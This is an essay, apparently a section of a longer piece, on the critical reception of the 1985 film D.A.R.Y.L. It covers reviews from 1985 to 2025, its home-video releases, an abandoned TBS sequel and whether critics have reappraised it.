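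According to Orndorf, the film's makers say in the making-of documentary that it failed because of poor marketing and tough competition. They have a point about the competition. *The Goonies*, a children's adventure produced by Spielberg, had opened a week earlier. *Cocoon*, which also featured Oliver, opened a week later, on the same day as Disney's *Return to Oz*. In July, Paramount released a competitor of its own, *Explorers*, about three boys who build a working spacecraft. But the reviews probably hurt the film too.

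### The reviews of 1985

Paul Attanasio of *The Washington Post* called the script "moronic" and found so many improbabilities in it that the suspense never took hold. He also thought Wincer had no sense of pace, only a love of filming helicopters and jet fighters. Vincent Canby of *The New York Times* was a little kinder, calling the film inoffensive, "not really bad" and "pretty silly". He suggested that it might be more profitable to shelve it and re-release some of its actors' earlier films.

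Other critics were bored. Leonard Maltin, on the television programme *Entertainment Tonight*, called it "one of the blandest movies I've seen all year" and blamed the direction in particular. Gene Siskel, who reviewed films on television with Roger Ebert, gave it a thumbs down for being predictable and formulaic. His criticism is compatible with Attanasio's that the plot was too improbable. Anyone who has seen *E.T.* can guess that Daryl will get home and still wonder why nobody from TASCOM looks for him there.

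Ebert disagreed with Siskel and recommended the film. He praised the ending and compared the theme to that of *Charly* (1968), in which surgeons temporarily turn a man with an intellectual disability into a genius. Most critics compared Daryl to visitors from space, but *Charly* is a better match in one way, because in both films scientists experiment on a mind and find that their subject is a person with attachments. Unlike Charly, who loses his intelligence, Daryl keeps his and has to learn when to hide it.

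The Enzian Theater's page for its anniversary screening quotes two more friendly reviews. *People* magazine wrote that for viewers with "mushy hearts" the film "satisfies like a summertime chocolate-chip ice-cream cone". Jay Boyar of the *Orlando Sentinel* complimented the location more than the actors, joking that Central Florida, which stands in for the town of Barkenton, gave the best performance.

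### The family story and the chase

Shepherd liked the lesson about fallibility that Daryl learns from baseball, and the suggestion that a computer brain can pick up emotion as easily as arithmetic. But he objected that once the scientists arrive from "those handy villains at the Pentagon", the film turns into a mechanical half-hour chase. He thought it cut corners to reach the happy ending that Ebert praised.

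He complains that the science fiction hardly gets going before the chase replaces it. This is largely fair, because Stewart and Lamb's disagreement about Daryl's feelings is the most interesting thing at TASCOM, and it ends when the chase begins. Nearly forty years later, Orndorf had much the same reaction. He enjoyed the first hour, missed "the intimacy of family life" in the last act, and thought the film was overdoing things by the time Daryl took off in the jet. The short two-star notice on Encyclopedia.com is also more favorable to the human characters than to the science.

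David Nusair of the website Reel Film Reviews preferred the action. He found the opening pursuit gripping and the third act "comparatively electrifying", but thought the long middle in suburbia dragged and counted the baseball among its dull digressions. He gave the film two stars out of four. His criticism of the baseball is more serious than it looks, because the game is the film's best evidence that Daryl is a person, and a viewer who is bored by then may not notice that he has done anything remarkable.

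### Borrowings from *E.T.* and the 2004 DVD

Hardly anyone disputes that the film borrows from Spielberg, but critics disagree about how well. Peter Nicholls, founder of The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, wrote in its entry on the film that it is "competently and even engagingly made" but "never ignites". He found the devices that had worked for Spielberg "comparatively inert" here. Orndorf is more generous and thinks the film handles the Spielberg atmosphere with authority in places.

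Daryl's death and revival may show what Nicholls meant. When Daryl drowns, Turtle insists that robots don't die and explains why. The explanation is clever, but it takes much of the grief out of the scene. In E.T., the boy who sheltered the alien is heartbroken when he seems to die, and the audience has no reason to expect E.T. back.

Paramount released the film on DVD in October 2004, at a list price of $14.99 and without extras, and the release prompted new reviews. Kimball thought the film was well-meaning but "so saccharine in delivery that it can be hard to take". He still recommended it to families. David Johnson of the website DVD Verdict called the plot preposterous and the acting wooden, except for Michael McKean's, but gave the acting a score of 85. He concluded that the film was formulaic but worth a look.

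Johnson also noted that some of the material is rough for a children's film. The boys swear and discuss whether Turtle's sister is a hooker, Turtle makes a joke about rape over a walkie-talkie, and a major character dies in another's arms. Johnson thought a new film with the same material would almost certainly be rated PG-13 instead of PG. The critics who called the film bland and sugary were probably thinking of the plot and the Richardsons' home life rather than Turtle's dialogue.

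### Does the film throw away its question about AI?

Walter Chaw wrote the harshest of the DVD reviews, giving the film half a star out of four on the website Film Freak Central in November 2004. He called it "nigh unwatchable" and accused it of stealing from nearly every science fiction film of its decade, including *Starman*, *WarGames* and *Firefox*, in which Clint Eastwood steals a Soviet jet. He also complained that the film threw away a chance to wonder about "the A.I. implications of adopting a really advanced toaster".

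Several scenes count against this, including Stewart and Lamb's dispute over Daryl's feelings, the Richardsons' visit to TASCOM and Lamb's defence of Daryl to General Graycliffe. These scenes are short, and Lamb's answer has problems, but a film that had discarded the question would not include them. Daryl also has a living body, so "toaster" describes him poorly.

Chaw's criticism is more convincing if the emphasis is on "adopting". Joyce and Andy spend months with Daryl without knowing about his brain. The escape begins soon after they find out, and the film ends when he comes home, so the audience never sees them bring up a child they know to be an android. They might have had to decide whether to tell his school, or what to do the next time he broke into a bank's computer. On Vinegar Syndrome's sales page, a buyer of the 2023 disc makes a gentler version of the same criticism, wishing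 that the film were longer and spent more time with the doctors, so that nobody changed sides so suddenly. The complaint about sudden changes applies most to Lamb.

Chaw's main objection, though, is that nobody in the film behaves like a human being. He complains that Turtle isn't jealous of his perfect friend and that the foster parents seem plastic. Joyce is a good counterexample, because her coldness toward a child who doesn't need her is unattractive and entirely believable. Like Brooks, Chaw finds the film's security arrangements easier to accept than its characters, but he does mock the FBI for letting the Richardsons visit a top-secret machine. In fact Stewart invites them, though it is still astonishing that TASCOM lets him.

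### The British discs, the abandoned sequel and the restoration

Fabulous Films released the film on Blu-ray in Britain in April 2019, more than four years before the American restoration. Blu-ray.com's *D.A.R.Y.L. Blu-ray Movie* lists the date as 22 April, but Dave, the host of the British website 60 Minutes With, gave 15 April in his review. A new DVD had come out on 1 April. Neither disc had extras, which Nick Joy of the website Sci-Fi Bulletin found appropriate, calling it "a vanilla release for a very vanilla film".

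In June 2020, the trade publication The Wrap reported that a half-hour comedy sequel was in development for the cable channel TBS, with Tony Hale as the grown-up Daryl (Collinson, 2020, *Paramount developing D.A.R.Y.L. TV series sequel for TBS*). Jody Lambert and Matt Oberg were writing it, according to Gizmodo's *TNT and TBS Are Developing a Sequel*. The studio's summary, quoted in SlashFilm's *'D.A.R.Y.L.' Sequel TV Series Starring Tony Hale In The Works*, describes a "top-secret, 10-year-old human weapon" who has become a 44-year-old struggling to keep up with the world.

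The idea had merit. In the film, the Pentagon is impatient for an adult version of Daryl, and the series would have supplied one decades later, when he was obsolete. But it was one of four projects that TBS and its sister channel TNT had in development, and most projects at that stage never reach the screen. This one apparently never got as far as a pilot, since no news of a pilot, a series order or a broadcast followed.

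The American label Vinegar Syndrome released its restoration, scanned in 4K from the original camera negative, on 24 November 2023. It added a commentary by Wincer and the documentary. The limited edition of 8,000 copies, boxed with a book of essays, has sold out. *D.A.R.Y.L. 4K Blu-ray* (2023), a notice on Blu-ray.com, announced a standard edition for January 2024.

Orndorf reviewed the restored edition in February 2024 and gave it 4.5 out of 5 for the whole package, including excellent picture quality and perfect marks for sound. He gave the film itself 3.5, but found it charming and thought Oliver hit "all the right notes".

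### Have critics changed their minds?

Favourable later reviews don't by themselves show that critics reappraised the film, as some accounts claim, because a minority already liked it in 1985, including Ebert, who recommended it. In a reappraisal, the newer reviews would be clearly warmer than the old ones, or would at least find merits that the critics of 1985 had missed. Orndorf's review is the best evidence of this, and Brooks also enjoyed the film in 2018, despite his objections to the Pentagon's plan.

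Many later critics repeat the earlier ones almost word for word. Joy (2019) could have guessed the whole plot after five minutes, which was also Siskel's complaint, and gave the film 6 out of 10, calling it "formulaic and unmemorable". Aune (2025), in *1985 Movie Reviews*, rewatched it for its fortieth anniversary and found it "just so bland", as Maltin had. Aune's verdict carries some weight because the series celebrates the films of 1985 and Aune makes a point of not reviewing them from memory. Common Sense Media, which advises parents about films, says it "falls flat" in a line on the film's Apple TV page.

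The film's review scores don't show a recovery either. In April 2026 it had 50% on Rotten Tomatoes, a website that measures the share of critics' reviews that are positive, and 55% from the site's audience. Apple TV's page shows an older critics' score of 53%, from eight favourable reviews out of 15. The score has therefore slipped slightly, but the change means very little because few critics have reviewed the film. The 2026 score rests on only 18 reviews, and one more favourable review would return it to 53%. *Explorers*, Paramount's other boys' adventure of that summer, has a nearly identical 49% on Rotten Tomatoes, but from 99 reviews.

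Much of the warmth comes from people who saw the film as children, on cable television or videotape. Several of them had already replied to Kimball's DVD review in 2004 to say how much they had loved it. One had just watched it for the first time in a decade and thought it held up "a lot better than I expected". Bromley (2025), in *Highs & Lows*, calls it a childhood favourite but mentions it only in passing, before discussing the films Wincer made in the 1990s. This affection probably helped to sell those 8,000 boxes, but it mostly reflects how the film seemed to nine-year-olds. Not everyone of that generation shares it. SlashFilm's writer grew up in the 1980s and had no memory of the film.

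Other praise comes from people with a reason to favor the film. Vinegar Syndrome calls it an "80s video store favorite" on the page where it sells the disc. Buyers there rate it 4.7 out of 5, but they already liked the idea of the film enough to pay for it, and some are praising the packaging. Dave, who promised "thrills, laughter and nostalgia in equal measure", reviewed a free disc from Fabulous Films. Reviewers often work from free copies, and he may have been sincere. The Enzian Theater used the same line to sell tickets six years later.

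The film also appears on lists including WhatCulture's twelve most underrated science fiction films of the 1980s (2020) and Taste of Cinema's ten most underrated films about artificial intelligence (2024). WhatCulture fairly praises its emotional stakes and darker moments. But a place on such a list is weak evidence that a film is underrated, because the writer has to fill a set number of places.

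People who came to the film late are more useful witnesses, because they have no childhood memories of it to protect. The critic who wrote Review Graveyard's *D.A.R.Y.L. (1985) (2019 Reissue)* was 15 when it came out and somehow missed it until the British reissue. The plot seemed "paper thin", and knowing the secret in advance spoiled part of the experience, but the friendship between Daryl and Turtle made the film enjoyable all the same. The score was 6 out of 10, the same as Joy's. One of Vinegar Syndrome's buyers had never seen it either, and went further, calling it "genuinely underrated" and noting that it came out well before Spielberg's *A.I.*
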